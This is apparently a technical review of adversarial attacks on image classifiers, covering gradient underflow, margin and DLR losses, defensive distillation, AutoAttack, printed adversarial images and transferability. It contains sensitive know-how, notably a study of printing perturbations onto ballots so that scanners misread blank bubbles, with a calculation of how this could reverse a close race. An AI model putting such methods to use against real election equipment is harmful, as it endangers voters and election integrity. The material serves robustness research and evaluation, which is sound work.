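This explains why the SimpleCNN trained on bubbles alone had no zero gradients on blank bubbles, even though its average confidence on them also rounded to 1. The average probability it gave to "mark" was about 10⁻²¹, small enough for the confidence to round to 1 but large enough for the format to represent easily. A confidence of exactly 1 is therefore a warning sign, but it does not by itself stop the attack.

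Mahmood and colleagues traced the failure by hand for two similar swatches in ResNet-20. The gradient was nonzero for the swatch with logits of 18.5 and −18.1 (a gap of 36.6), but zero for the one with logits of 49.2 and −48.6 (a gap of 97.8). Their explanation is broadly right, but exp(−97.8) is about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, which the 32-bit format can still represent at reduced precision. It becomes zero only if the software or hardware replaces such numbers with zero, as some do for speed, or if a later multiplication by small weights shrinks it further. Numbers keep their full precision down to about 10⁻³⁸, so the gradient is at risk of becoming zero once the gap exceeds about 87.

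They also blame TensorFloat-32, a faster format that Nvidia chips use for some calculations. It stores fewer digits but has the same range of exponents, so it makes the logits less accurate but barely changes when a probability underflows. They did not test 64-bit arithmetic, which can represent exp(−700) and should remove the problem at these gaps.

The gaps are probably so large because a black disc is very easy to tell from an empty oval, so training does little except make the network more confident. A random start does not reliably help, since a slightly altered black disc still has a huge gap.

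### The margin loss and defensive distillation

An attack can avoid the problem by working with the logits before the softmax turns them into probabilities. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, used a loss of this kind. Its untargeted form is:

margin loss = highest logit among the wrong classes − logit of the true class

The loss is negative while the classifier is right and positive once it is wrong. Its slope is always 1 for the leading wrong class and −1 for the true class, so a bubble with a gap of 110 gives as clear a direction as one with a gap of 1. Their own version was targeted and also let the attacker set how confident the wrong answer should be.

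Carlini and Wagner compared seven objectives on MNIST. Cross-entropy always succeeded, but in targeted attacks on randomly chosen classes it needed an average Euclidean change of 4.35, compared with 3.47 for the margin loss. Their attack minimises a weighted sum of the loss and the size of the change, so the size of the loss's slope matters as well as its sign. The average slope of the cross-entropy was about a millionth near the original image and about a half near the adversarial example, so no single weighting suits both. FGSM and PGD discard the size of the slope, so they avoid this difficulty unless the slope vanishes altogether.

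The margin loss also exposed the weakness of defensive distillation, at the time a promising defence. It works as follows:

1. Train a network with its logits divided by a constant T, the temperature, before the softmax.
2. Use that network's probabilities as labels for the training images.
3. Train a second network of the same design on these labels, again dividing its logits by T.
4. Use the second network without the division.

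To give confident answers during training, the second network has to learn logits about T times larger than usual. Carlini and Wagner found that the sum of the absolute logits averaged 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in one distilled at a temperature of 100. At that temperature, a gap of 5 between logits would grow to about 500, far beyond the point where 32-bit arithmetic gives zero.

In the original evaluation of the defence, the attack's success rate on MNIST fell from 91 per cent at a temperature of 1 to 24 per cent at 5 and 0.5 per cent at 100. Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded on every image. Their max-norm attack needed an average change of 0.18 on distilled MNIST networks, compared with 0.16 on ordinary ones, so distillation had made adversarial examples harder to find without moving them much further from the original images.

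They also repaired the old L-BFGS attack by dividing the logits by T before computing the cross-entropy. The same change did not fix FGSM, and they could not explain why, so vanishing gradients may not be the only reason attacks fail on distilled networks.

### The difference-of-logits ratio

The margin loss still depends on the scale of the logits. Multiplying every logit by 100 makes the loss 100 times larger, although the classifier's answers stay the same. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, used a loss that removes this dependence, the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR):

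DLR loss = −(logit of the true class − highest wrong logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

The chicken image has logits of 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog, so its loss is −1.2/1.9, or about −0.63. Multiplying all three logits by 100 would not change the loss.

The formula needs at least three classes because its denominator uses the third-highest logit. If the second-highest logit replaced it in a two-class model, the numerator and denominator would be equal for any correctly classified image, and the loss would be −1 regardless of the logits. Its gradient would then be zero, which is the problem the attack was meant to avoid. Mahmood and colleagues dropped the denominator for their ballot classifiers, which leaves the untargeted margin loss.

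Two-class problems also allow an unusually clean comparison of the losses. The cross-entropy then equals log(1 + exp(margin loss)), so it rises exactly when the margin loss rises, and without rounding error their gradients would have the same sign at every pixel. Any difference between their results must come from rounding error. The table gives robust accuracy under APGD with each loss.

| Classifier | Training data | Loss | ε = 8/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
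|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | With swatches | Cross-entropy | 100% | 49.2% | 0% | 45.3% |
| VGG-16 | With swatches | Margin | 100% | 49.5% | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet-20 | With swatches | Cross-entropy | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| ResNet-20 | With swatches | Margin | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet-20 | Bubbles only | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-20 | Bubbles only | Margin | 100% | 99.5% | 50.0% | 0% |
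| CaiT | Bubbles only | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 50.1% | 0% |
| CaiT | Bubbles only | Margin | 100% | 100% | 50.1% | 0% |

With the margin loss, robust accuracy never rises as ε increases and always reaches zero by 255/255. The SVM and CaiT results are nearly the same with either loss, as expected mathematically for networks without vanishing gradients. Twins usually shows little difference too, but when it was trained with swatches, its robust accuracy at 4/255 was 24.3 per cent under cross-entropy and 1.1 per cent under the margin loss.

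The broken attack gave accurate scores in some cases, but a tester who saw only the cross-entropy scores could not have told which ones were accurate. ResNet-20 trained on bubbles alone does resist small changes, as results with both losses show at 8/255. After training with swatches, the same design has no robustness even at 4/255, where its cross-entropy score was 16.8 per cent.

Many scores are close to 50 per cent because blank bubbles are easier to attack than filled ones. At 16/255, the margin attack made every classifier trained with swatches read all the blank bubbles as marked, while several of them still read all or nearly all the filled bubbles correctly. The average score does not show this difference, which matters because the printer needs to attack only blank bubbles.

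Training with swatches usually made a classifier easier to attack, probably because it moved the boundary closer to the blank bubbles. VGG-16 was the exception. Its accuracy at 8/255 was 100 per cent with swatches and 13.7 per cent without. Model size made no consistent difference. ResNet-20 and Twins were the most vulnerable, and the small SimpleCNN was among the most resistant.

### Printing the attack

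Mahmood and colleagues then printed 500 attacked blank bubbles at each ε on an office laser printer and scanned them. A black-and-white laser printer imitates grey with patterns of black dots, which destroys much of a faint perturbation. Printing also made unaltered bubbles darker and noisier, and the accuracy of the four classifiers they checked fell to between 75 and 86 per cent on printed bubbles. They therefore trained another network to clean up the scans before classification, which restored accuracy to over 99 per cent for the three classifiers that were neural networks.

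The table gives the share of blank bubbles that each classifier, trained with swatches, read as marked.

| Classifier | Printed, no attack | Printed, ε = 8/255 | Printed, ε = 16/255 | Digital, ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 15.2% | 77.4% | 100% | 100% |
| CaiT | 0% | 2.6% | 86.4% | 100% |
| Twins | 0% | 15.8% | 15.6% | 100% |
| ResNet-20 | 0.6% | 1.6% | 3.8% | 100% |
| SimpleCNN | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
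| VGG-16 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The researchers judged a change of 16/255 to be noticeable on a screen but not on paper, though they did not base this on a test with voters.

CaiT is more worrying than the SVM, although the SVM looks worst, because CaiT made no mistakes on unaltered blanks. The SVM misread 15 per cent of printed blank bubbles without any attack, so no election office would accept it. Oddly, the error rate for Twins stayed at about 16 per cent as the attack strength rose from 4/255 to 64/255. Something other than attack strength, such as how particular bubbles happened to print, may decide which ones fail.

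These figures could understate the threat. The attack did not account for the printer or the clean-up network, and a better attack could account for both. All the bubbles on a ballot are supposed to look the same, so an attacker could print many patterns, keep the one that worked best and use it on every ballot. The experiment does not show how reliably a single pattern would work from one scan to the next.

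### How a 10 per cent success rate can reverse a close race

A robust accuracy of 90 per cent would be far above the record on CIFAR-10, but it might not be enough for an election. Mahmood and colleagues give an example based on Nevada's 2020 state legislative races, in which about 12 per cent of voters left the contest blank. Before the attack, the winner has 41.5 per cent and the loser 39.5 per cent. They assume that every ballot carries the printed pattern next to the loser's name and that the scanner misreads the pattern 10 per cent of the time. They also assume that 30 per cent of voters whose ballots come back as overvotes submit them anyway, so those ballots count for neither candidate.

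loser = 39.5 + 12 × 0.1 = 40.7

winner = 41.5 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.3) = 40.3

The original loser now leads. The starting shares contain an error, since they and the blank ballots add up to only 93 per cent. With starting shares of 45 and 43 per cent, the original winner ends with 43.65 per cent and the original loser with 44.2 per cent, so the original loser still leads.

About half of the swing comes from the overvotes. If every voter whose ballot was returned asked for a new one and it counted as intended, the loser would gain only the 1.2 points from blank contests, and the attack would need a success rate above 16.7 per cent to close a gap of 2 points. In the printed tests at 16/255, the attack exceeded that rate against CaiT and the SVM and fell just short against Twins. The 30 per cent figure is an assumption, supported by the researchers' own experience that voters often resubmit such ballots.

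The attack would also be conspicuous. In the example, the scanner would return about 4 per cent of all ballots as overvotes, or around 1,400 in a race with 34,000 votes. The paper ballots would still show empty bubbles, so a hand recount or a well-designed audit could catch the wrong result. The attacker would need a race that was close enough to reverse, had many blank votes and did not end in a recount. In five battleground states in 2020, 21 of 776 state legislative races had margins below 2 per cent.

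### Confidence and robustness scores

Ballot classifiers are an extreme case, but unusually high or low confidence also distorts robustness scores on ordinary image benchmarks. In *Exploring misclassifications of robust neural networks to enhance adversarial attacks*, Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2023) examined 21 CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist attacks. Most had an average confidence of about 0.67 on clean images. Two averaged about 0.95, and another two never gave any class a probability above 0.51. For these four networks, PGD with cross-entropy overestimated robust accuracy by more than 7 percentage points compared with stronger attacks. The errors for the other 17 were smaller.

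An earlier version of the work, by Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021), gives scores for each loss. Mustafa and colleagues' network, with very large logits, scored 19.1 per cent under cross-entropy and 0.1 per cent under the margin loss. This is the same failure as with the ballots. An underconfident network by Jin and Rinard scored 52.3 per cent under cross-entropy, 47.8 under the margin loss and 21.3 under DLR.

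Rounding to zero cannot explain the underconfident case. Schwinn and colleagues suggest that the loss hardly changes from one step to the next when all the logits are close to zero. But a gradient-sign attack uses only the sign of the gradient, not its size, so how the loss weights the classes may matter more. If all ten classes have similar probabilities, the cross-entropy gradient gives similar weight to raising each of the nine wrong classes, instead of concentrating on the one closest to overtaking the correct class.

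Their own loss, Jitter, rescales the logits to a fixed range before the softmax, replaces the cross-entropy with a Euclidean distance, and adds random noise to the output so that the attack explores more classes. On Jin and Rinard's network, rescaling alone cut robust accuracy from 52.3 to 18.3 per cent, and the full method cut it to 7.5 per cent. Rescaling inside the attack does not change the network's answers, so most of the apparent robustness came from the scale of its logits. This is stronger evidence than the comparison between networks, because only four of those networks had unusual confidence and each had a different defence.

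Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, worked out how best to rescale the logits. They divide them all by the gap between the top two, treating that gap as a constant, and multiply by a number t. The gap seen by the softmax is then always t. They choose t to make the most important part of the gradient as large as possible compared with the rounding error. With two classes, this means maximising:

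t / (1 + exp(t))

The maximum is about 0.278, at t = 1.28. At a gap of 20, the expression is only about 4 × 10⁻⁸. With more classes, the best t depends on all the logits, so their attack recalculates it at every step.

An earlier method set t to 1, which gives 0.269 in the two-class case, 3 per cent below the maximum. This fits the reported results, in which recalculating t improved the attack by less than 0.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and made it very slightly worse on ImageNet.

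Rescaling made a much larger difference. A CIFAR-10 network with a defence called neural level sets scored 79.1 per cent under PGD with cross-entropy and 40.1 per cent with either the margin loss or the rescaled cross-entropy. For 14 of 15 CIFAR-10 networks at about 8/255, 100 steps with the rescaled loss came within 0.4 points of AutoAttack, which takes at least 4,900 steps. The plain margin loss was less consistent and sometimes did worse than cross-entropy, probably because the only wrong class it uses is the highest-scoring one.

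Yu and colleagues attribute the improvement to smaller floating-point errors. This explanation is convincing for networks with huge logits, but many of the other networks are not confident enough for their gradients to vanish. With ten classes, rescaling also changes how much weight each wrong class gets, which could account for much of the gain. Running the original attack in 64-bit arithmetic would help separate the two effects.

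Changing the loss made little difference to one network's score. Ding and colleagues' MMA network, one of the two overconfident networks, scored 47.7 per cent under cross-entropy, 48.7 under the margin loss and 47.1 under the recalculated loss, but 39.8 under AutoAttack.

### AutoAttack's four attacks

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that an evaluation would not depend on one loss or on the tester's choice of settings. It combines four attacks:

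- APGD with the cross-entropy loss
- APGD with a targeted version of DLR, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that reaches another class, also with nine targets
- Square Attack, which makes up to 5,000 queries and uses no gradients

An image counts as correctly classified only if the network labels it correctly under all four attacks. If two attacks each fool a network on 40 per cent of images, together they could fool it on up to 80 per cent, because they may succeed on different images.

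APGD adjusts its step size as it runs. It starts with large steps to search widely and records the image with the highest loss so far. At set checkpoints, if the loss has not been rising often enough, it halves the step and continues from that image. The smaller steps let APGD gradually approach a peak in the loss, whereas ordinary PGD with a badly chosen step can jump back and forth across it. But smaller steps do not help when the gradient is exactly zero, as the ballot results show, so AutoAttack also needs the other losses. The usual version of AutoAttack would not run unchanged on a ballot classifier, because there is only one wrong class.

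A recent example shows why testing with a single well-known attack is not enough. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained CIFAR-10 classifiers by rewarding correct guesses instead of minimising cross-entropy. Their six-layer network was 56 per cent accurate under PGD, compared with 5 per cent for an ordinary one. Its gradients were small and their direction was inconsistent from one attack step to the next. The cosine similarity between successive gradients fell to about −0.2, compared with about 0.8 for the ordinary network.

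The two networks scored 16.7 and 15.4 per cent under APGD with cross-entropy, and 12.0 and 11.6 per cent under Square Attack. The advantage of the new training had almost disappeared, although scores are not comparable across attacks, since the ordinary network did better under these two than under PGD. Adversarial examples made on the ordinary network reduced the accuracy of the network with the new training to 8.3 per cent. Zou and colleagues conclude that this training makes adversarial examples harder to find but does not remove them.

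elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, reach a more optimistic conclusion from weaker tests. They trained about 2,200 versions of a network that detects intrusions in computer traffic, and attacked them with FGSM, the basic iterative method and PGD. Shallow networks with ReLU units resisted best, and the two researchers call such a design inherently robust. Yet they attribute the advantage of ReLU to gradient masking, which would make the networks look robust to exactly these three attacks. An attack without gradients, or adversarial examples made on their more vulnerable networks, would show how much of the robustness is real.

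## Whether the most confident adversarial images are the strongest

Researchers often call an adversarial example strong if the model assigns high confidence to the wrong class. For an attacker, a strong image is one that still fools a model when conditions change, for instance after someone prints and photographs it, or when a different network classifies it. The attacker can measure the confidence beforehand, so it would be convenient if high confidence predicted success in either case.

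### Printing and photographing the images

Kurakin and colleagues tried the first in 2016, using Inception v3 and the three attacks from their ε sweep. They printed clean and attacked images in pairs on an office printer and photographed the sheets with a phone. They held the phone roughly straight on, in normal indoor light, but deliberately did not control the exact angle, distance or lighting. Codes in the corners of each sheet let software straighten the photograph and crop out each image. If the software could not find a corner, they discarded the whole photograph. They usually lost 3 to 6 per cent of the images this way, and never more than 10 per cent.

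*Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) compared printed adversarial stickers with their digital originals and found that 99.34 per cent of the pixels differed. An attack that depends on exact pixel values should therefore fail after printing.

To measure this, Kurakin and colleagues defined the destruction rate. It starts from the images that the network classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it:

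destruction rate = images whose attacked version the network gets right once photographed / all images on which the digital attack succeeded

If 50 attacks succeed on the computer and the network correctly classifies 20 of the photographed versions, the destruction rate is 40 per cent, and a lower rate is better for the attacker.

For each attack and each ε, they used two sets of 102 images. They picked the first at random. For the second, they kept only images where the network classified the clean version correctly, the attack pushed the true class out of the top five, and the network gave its wrong answer a confidence of at least 0.8. This set represents an attacker who tests the images first and prints only the most promising ones.

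| Attack | Images | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Random | 61.1% | 46.7% | 33.3% | 12.5% |
| FGSM | Confident errors | 49.5% | 32.4% | 14.6% | 5.1% |
| Basic iterative | Random | 71.7% | 52.4% | 52.1% | 40.4% |
| Basic iterative | Confident errors | 80.8% | 77.5% | 64.7% | 60.0% |
| Iterative least-likely-class | Random | 82.1% | 90.3% | 86.3% | 72.2% |
| Iterative least-likely-class | Confident errors | 93.1% | 91.9% | 88.9% | 87.5% |

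At an ε of 16, choosing confident errors cut the destruction rate for FGSM from 12.5 to 5.1 per cent. It raised the rate from 40.4 to 60.0 per cent for the basic iterative method and from 72.2 to 87.5 per cent for the least-likely-class method.

Kurakin and colleagues had not expected this. They suggest that iterative attacks often reach very high confidence through "subtle co-adaptations", combinations of many pixel values so precise that the camera destroys their effect. FGSM takes one coarse step and cannot fine-tune the pixels, so a confident error means that the coarse pattern happens to work well on that photograph.

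A second experiment fits this explanation. On 1,000 images at an ε of 16, changing the brightness or contrast undid fewer than 5 per cent of the FGSM and basic iterative attacks, and fewer than 20 per cent of the least-likely-class attacks. Blur, noise and JPEG compression, which disturb fine detail, undid as many as 80 to 90 per cent of the iterative attacks. This shows that iterative perturbations are fragile, but the experiment did not compare confident errors with less confident ones.

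### What 102 images can support

The random sets are smaller than they look, because the destruction rate counts only successful attacks. For FGSM at an ε of 16, the percentages are consistent with 6 of 48 images in the random set and 5 of 99 in the selected one, a difference that could easily be chance. The two increases at that ε are harder to attribute to chance. The best evidence against chance is that, at every ε, selection lowers the rate for FGSM and raises it for the iterative attacks.

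The sets differ in how fragile their images are, as well as in confidence. Photographing an image can cause a misclassification without any attack, and an image misclassified for this reason can hardly count as rescued. In the selected sets at an ε of 16, the network correctly classified 81.8 per cent of the photographs of clean images for FGSM, but 93.3 and 95.8 per cent for the two iterative attacks. The FGSM selection therefore favoured images that were fragile before any attack, perhaps because one crude step produces confident errors mainly on those.

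A rough correction is to divide each destruction rate by the share of accuracy that clean images keep when photographed. Selection then changes the rate from about 13 to 6 per cent for FGSM, from 45 to 64 for the basic iterative method and from 81 to 91 for the least-likely-class method. It still lowers the rate for FGSM and raises it for the iterative attacks, but the increases are smaller than before the correction.

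Kurakin and colleagues also point out that the iterative attacks caused fewer errors overall in the selected sets. This is weaker evidence than the destruction rate, because the random sets include pictures that the network gets wrong anyway. The basic iterative method at an ε of 16 lowered accuracy on photographs by 24 percentage points in the random set and by 33 points in the selected one, so an attacker using that method would still gain by testing images before printing them.

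Even for FGSM, selection helps the attack only on the network's first answer. At an ε of 8, the true class returned to the top five after photographing in 70.8 per cent of the selected images, compared with 40.0 per cent of the random images on which the attack had pushed it out. The photographed images were still misclassified, but the true class was often among the network's next four answers.

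### Equal confidence from very different logits

Confidence also stops distinguishing between images once it is close to 1. Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018) demonstrated this in *How the Softmax Output is Misleading* with ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network. They repeatedly changed a photograph of an Arctic fox to raise the logit for "radio".

| Image | Predicted class | Highest logit | Second-highest | Confidence |
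|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Arctic fox | about 20 | about 5 | 0.99 |
| Attacked | Radio | about 100 | about 10 | 1 |
| Attacked further | Radio | about 500 | about 12 | 1 |
| Attacked further still | Radio | about 4,000 | about 40 | 1 |

No photograph in the ImageNet validation set gave this network a logit above about 52 for any class, or above about 23 for "radio".

To see why the confidence stays the same, divide the top and bottom of the softmax formula by the exponential of the highest logit. None of the other 999 classes can have a logit above the second-highest, so:

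confidence ≥ 1 / (1 + 999 × exp(−gap between the top two logits))

With logits of 100 and 10, the gap is 90 and the confidence falls short of 1 by less than 10⁻³⁶. With logits of 500 and 12, the shortfall is below 10⁻²⁰⁸. In 32-bit arithmetic, a gap of about 24 is enough to make the confidence exactly 1. Beyond that point, the attack can continue for hundreds of steps without visibly changing the confidence.

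Ozbulak and colleagues could also make the confidence fall while the logits grew. Starting from a photograph of an apple, they raised two classes together, always pushing harder on the one that was behind. When two classes are far ahead of the rest, the confidence depends only on the gap between them:

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap))

The top two logits rose from about 39 and 38 to 190 and 189, and then to 523 and 522, while the confidence fell from 0.75 to 0.71 and then 0.57. The logits are rounded, since a gap of exactly 1 would give 0.73 each time, and the stated confidences correspond to gaps of 1.10, 0.90 and 0.28. In the last image, the third class had a logit of about 14, too low to affect the confidence. Raising the logits of ten classes together in the same way could lower the confidence to just over 10 per cent.

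A check for high confidence would miss the last apple image, but its top logit is ten times higher than any from an ordinary photograph. Ozbulak and colleagues therefore propose checking for abnormal logits as a first line of defence. An attacker who knew about this check could stop the attack earlier.

### Transfer as a test of strength

Ozbulak and colleagues measured the strength of adversarial images by whether they transferred to other networks. They attacked 2,500 photographs for 500 steps on each of three networks and checked after every step whether the image also fooled the other two. When the attack raised the score of a single class, confidence reached 1 almost at once, but the share of images that transferred kept growing. When it raised the scores of two classes on VGG-16, confidence stayed near 0.6 as transfer to ResNet-50 increased.

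This is good evidence that confidence misses something, but it does not show that higher logits cause transfer. The attack had no limit on the size of the change, so the images moved further from the originals as the logits rose, and larger changes transfer better in any case. Ozbulak and colleagues also dropped the 200 to 500 images in each comparison that had not transferred by the last step, so transfer was bound to reach nearly 100 per cent. They warn that the highest logit is not a sufficient measure either, because it drops quickly when the attack raises several classes at once.

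Carlini and Wagner had already found a connection between logits and transfer. Their attack has a setting, κ, for how far the target class must lead. The targeted loss is:

loss = max(highest other logit − target logit, −κ)

The parameter κ sets how far the target class's logit must lead all others before the loss stops falling. A tie is enough when κ is 0, while a κ of 20 requires a lead of 20. Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks on separate halves of the training images, attacked one and tested the adversarial images on the other. The share that also fooled the second network rose linearly as κ went from 0 to 20, then levelled off near 100 per cent. When the second network was protected by defensive distillation, reaching 100 per cent took a κ of 40.

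Carlini and Wagner called the results "high-confidence adversarial examples", although confidence could not have guided the attack for most of that range. With ten classes, a lead of 5 means a confidence of at least 0.943, and a lead of 10 means at least 0.9996. At 20, the computed confidence is exactly 1. About half of the improvement in transfer between the two ordinary networks therefore came while the confidence rose by less than 0.0004, and the computed confidence did not change during any of the improvement between leads of 20 and 40. On this point, Carlini and Wagner's results agree with those of Ozbulak and colleagues.

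Carlini and Wagner's results do not contradict those from the printed photographs. Carlini and Wagner required the same attack to give the wrong class a larger lead, and the attack could change the image more to achieve this because their method minimises the change without capping it. Those images may transfer better because they have changed more. Kurakin and colleagues kept ε fixed and compared different images by their confidence. An image that gains confidence within a fixed ε may do so through details that are easily destroyed.

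### A larger margin within the same ε

In *Logit Margin Matters*, Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023) separated the logit margin from the size of the change by running targeted attacks on ImageNet networks for 300 sign steps with ε fixed at 16. With cross-entropy, the target's margin grew quickly and then stopped growing, because the softmax already gave the target a probability close to 1. Dividing the logits by 5 inside the attack delays this point. A margin of 10 then counts as a margin of 2, so the attack keeps increasing it.

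The table shows how often another network gave the attacker's chosen class.

| Attacked network | Tested network | Cross-entropy | Logits divided by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | 42.7% | 77.8% |
| ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | 29.1% | 66.1% |
| ResNet-50 | Inception v3 | 4.6% | 12.2% |
| VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | 0.6% | 6.9% |
| Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | 1.8% | 2.1% |

A larger margin can therefore improve transfer without a larger ε, though it hardly helped when the attacked network was Inception v3. Weng and colleagues blame the vanishing gradient of cross-entropy, but for a sign step the gradient's direction probably matters more than its size. Dividing the logits makes the attack act against all the non-target classes instead of mainly the few with the highest logits. Dividing by 100 is almost the same as raising the target logit alone, and the two gave similar transfer to DenseNet-121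 (72.3 and 71.8 per cent). Both did worse than dividing by 5, so raising the target logit as much as possible did not give the best transfer.

These results also show that extra steps do not always make an attack overfit. Between 20 and 300 steps, transfer from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 rose from 27.0 to 42.7 per cent with cross-entropy, and from 33.3 to 77.8 per cent with the divided logits. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes a 2021 study that likewise found earlier work had underestimated targeted attacks by stopping them after a few steps. When Weng and colleagues divided the logits by 10, even images targeting the lowest-ranked of the 1,000 classes transferred 62.5 per cent of the time, compared with 7.0 per cent under plain cross-entropy. So far-fetched targets alone do not explain why the least-likely-class images of 2016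 transferred poorly.

But all of these attacks also resized the image at random and averaged gradients over past steps, which makes it harder to exploit exact pixel values. Kurakin and colleagues did neither. A larger margin may help only when the attack is kept from achieving it through details specific to one network.

### Evidence from commercial services

One study appears to conflict with the earlier results. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) tested adversarial images on cloud services from Google, Amazon, Baidu and Alibaba. Success rose almost linearly with the gap between the top two probabilities, but the gap between the top two logits was not a significant predictor. Raising κ did not reliably increase success either. With one of the attacked networks, raising it from 60 to 200 brought no improvement against Amazon's service.

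The study pooled images from many networks, whose logits differ in scale. This scale has no effect on a network's answers, so a lead of 20 is meaningful only in comparison with other leads on the same network. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) defends against attackers who rely on a model's scores by multiplying the logits by a random number before the softmax. The predicted class stays the same, but the confidence fluctuates and misleads the attacker.

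The pool also included attacks that stop almost as soon as the label changes. Their images have nearly equal top probabilities, so confidence can still vary and separate a bare success from a clear one. Carlini and Wagner's larger values of κ and most of the steps taken by Ozbulak and colleagues are beyond that range. The values of 60 and 200 are also beyond the point where transfer levelled off on MNIST.

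Perturbation size is again a confounder. In the cloud tests, the Euclidean size of the perturbation correlated with the misclassification rate at more than 0.8. Attacks that stop at the boundary make the smallest changes, so part of the apparent effect of confidence may come from size.

### Margins that other networks share

A recent benchmark confirms the 2016 pattern that success on the attacked network poorly predicts transfer. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) attacked ResNet-50 at an ε of 16/255 and tested the images on seven other networks and five defences. An iterative attack fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6 per cent of images, while FGSM fooled it on only 49.2 per cent. FGSM did better on the other twelve targets, averaging 28.7 per cent to the iterative attack's 21.7 per cent.

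In their targeted tests, two attacks that work on the logits, including a version of the method by Weng and colleagues, produced the chosen class only about 57 per cent of the time on ResNet-50 and averaged 11 per cent on the other target models. An older attack, Po+Trip, always succeeded on ResNet-50 but averaged 4 per cent on the others. Clean feature mixup, the best of the attacks that Wang and colleagues group by their objective, reached 99.1 per cent on ResNet-50 and averaged 32 per cent on the others. It randomly mixes the network's internal values for ordinary photographs into those for the attacked image, so the perturbation has to work despite these changes.

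Wang and colleagues conclude that attacks on internal features consistently transfer better than attacks on logits. Their results support this only for clean feature mixup, since the other two feature attacks transferred less well on average than the logit attacks. The success of mixing fits the co-adaptation account, because a perturbation that relies on a precise combination of values would fail when features are mixed.

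A theoretical result in *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026), a paper on generating adversarial images, makes the condition explicit. Let m be the target's margin in an idealised model, and let D be an upper limit on the average disagreement between real models and that ideal. Under the paper's assumptions:

share of models that give the target class ≥ 1 − 2D / m²

If D is 1, a margin of 2 guarantees transfer to at least half of the models, and a margin of 4 guarantees transfer to at least 87.5 per cent. The guarantee improves only because D stays fixed. If doubling the margin also quadrupled D, the guarantee would remain at one half. Co-adapted pixels would have this kind of effect, because they would increase both the margin on the attacked network and its disagreement with the others.

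Confidence carries over poorly between models. *If It's Good Enough for You, It's Good Enough for Me* (2026), a study of audio classifiers, notes that transformers typically give much higher confidence scores than convolutional networks, so a signal can keep its class on a second model with a score close to noise. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) attacked the confidence of models that answer questions about pictures. It measured how well each model's token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Perturbations made on Gemma 3 lowered that model's score by 0.44 to 0.51, but lowered three other models' scores by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average.

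These comparisons all use averages over many images. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) found that it is difficult to predict whether a particular adversarial example will transfer. In its targeted tests, no starting image had an expected transfer rate above 0.6.

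## Reading ImageNet classifiers' mistakes one by one

Unlike adversarial examples, mistakes on unaltered photographs don't depend on an attacker's choices. Even the best ImageNet classifiers get thousands of the 50,000 validation photographs wrong, and the most direct way to find out why is to look at the misclassified photographs.

### The usual procedure

1. Run the classifier on labelled images that it did not train on.
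2. For each image, record the label, the predicted class, the confidence, and the probability that the classifier gives to the label.
3. Keep the images where the prediction and the label differ.
4. Sort them so that the worst errors come first.
5. Look at the top of the list, perhaps the first fifty or hundred images, in the form in which the classifier received them.
6. Write down a likely cause for each error, then group the causes and count them.

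A classifier's mistake may come from an earlier stage of the system, so it matters to see the input the classifier received. *Practical Methodology*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016), gives an example from Google's Street View. One program cropped each photograph around the house number, and a network then read the digits. When the developers looked at the network's most confident mistakes, they saw that the crops were so tight that they cut off some of the digits. Wider crops made the whole system much more accurate, although the network then had to handle more variation in the size and position of the numbers.

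The chapter also recommends looking at the worst errors on the training images, where faulty labels do the most harm. In October 2020 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote that anyone who sorts a dataset by loss is "guaranteed to find something unexpected, strange and helpful". *Clean labels using your model loss*, a tutorial for the data-labelling tool Rubrix, quotes this advice and uses it to find more than 50 wrong labels in the training set of a well-known text benchmark. In the programming library fastai, the built-in command plot_top_losses displays the highest-loss examples.

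Reading the errors at the top of a sorted list helps find faults but doesn't show how common they are. If 40 of the first 50 errors have the same cause, that cause might still be rare among the thousands of others. A random sample avoids this problem. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) collected 27,537 cases in which a model kept giving a wrong answer when the image changed. The paper describes a plan, not yet completed, for two people to rate 200 of these cases without knowing which model gave each answer. The 200 are drawn at random from 18 subgroups and weighted to represent the whole collection.

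### Sorting by loss or by confidence

Ranking errors by loss can give a different order from ranking them by confidence, because loss depends only on the probability of the labeled class and confidence only on that of the predicted class.

| Photograph | Prediction | Confidence | Probability of the label | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Wrong | 0.50 | 0.000001 | 13.8 |
| B | Wrong | 0.95 | 0.049 | 3.0 |
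| C | Right | 0.04 | 0.04 | 3.2 |

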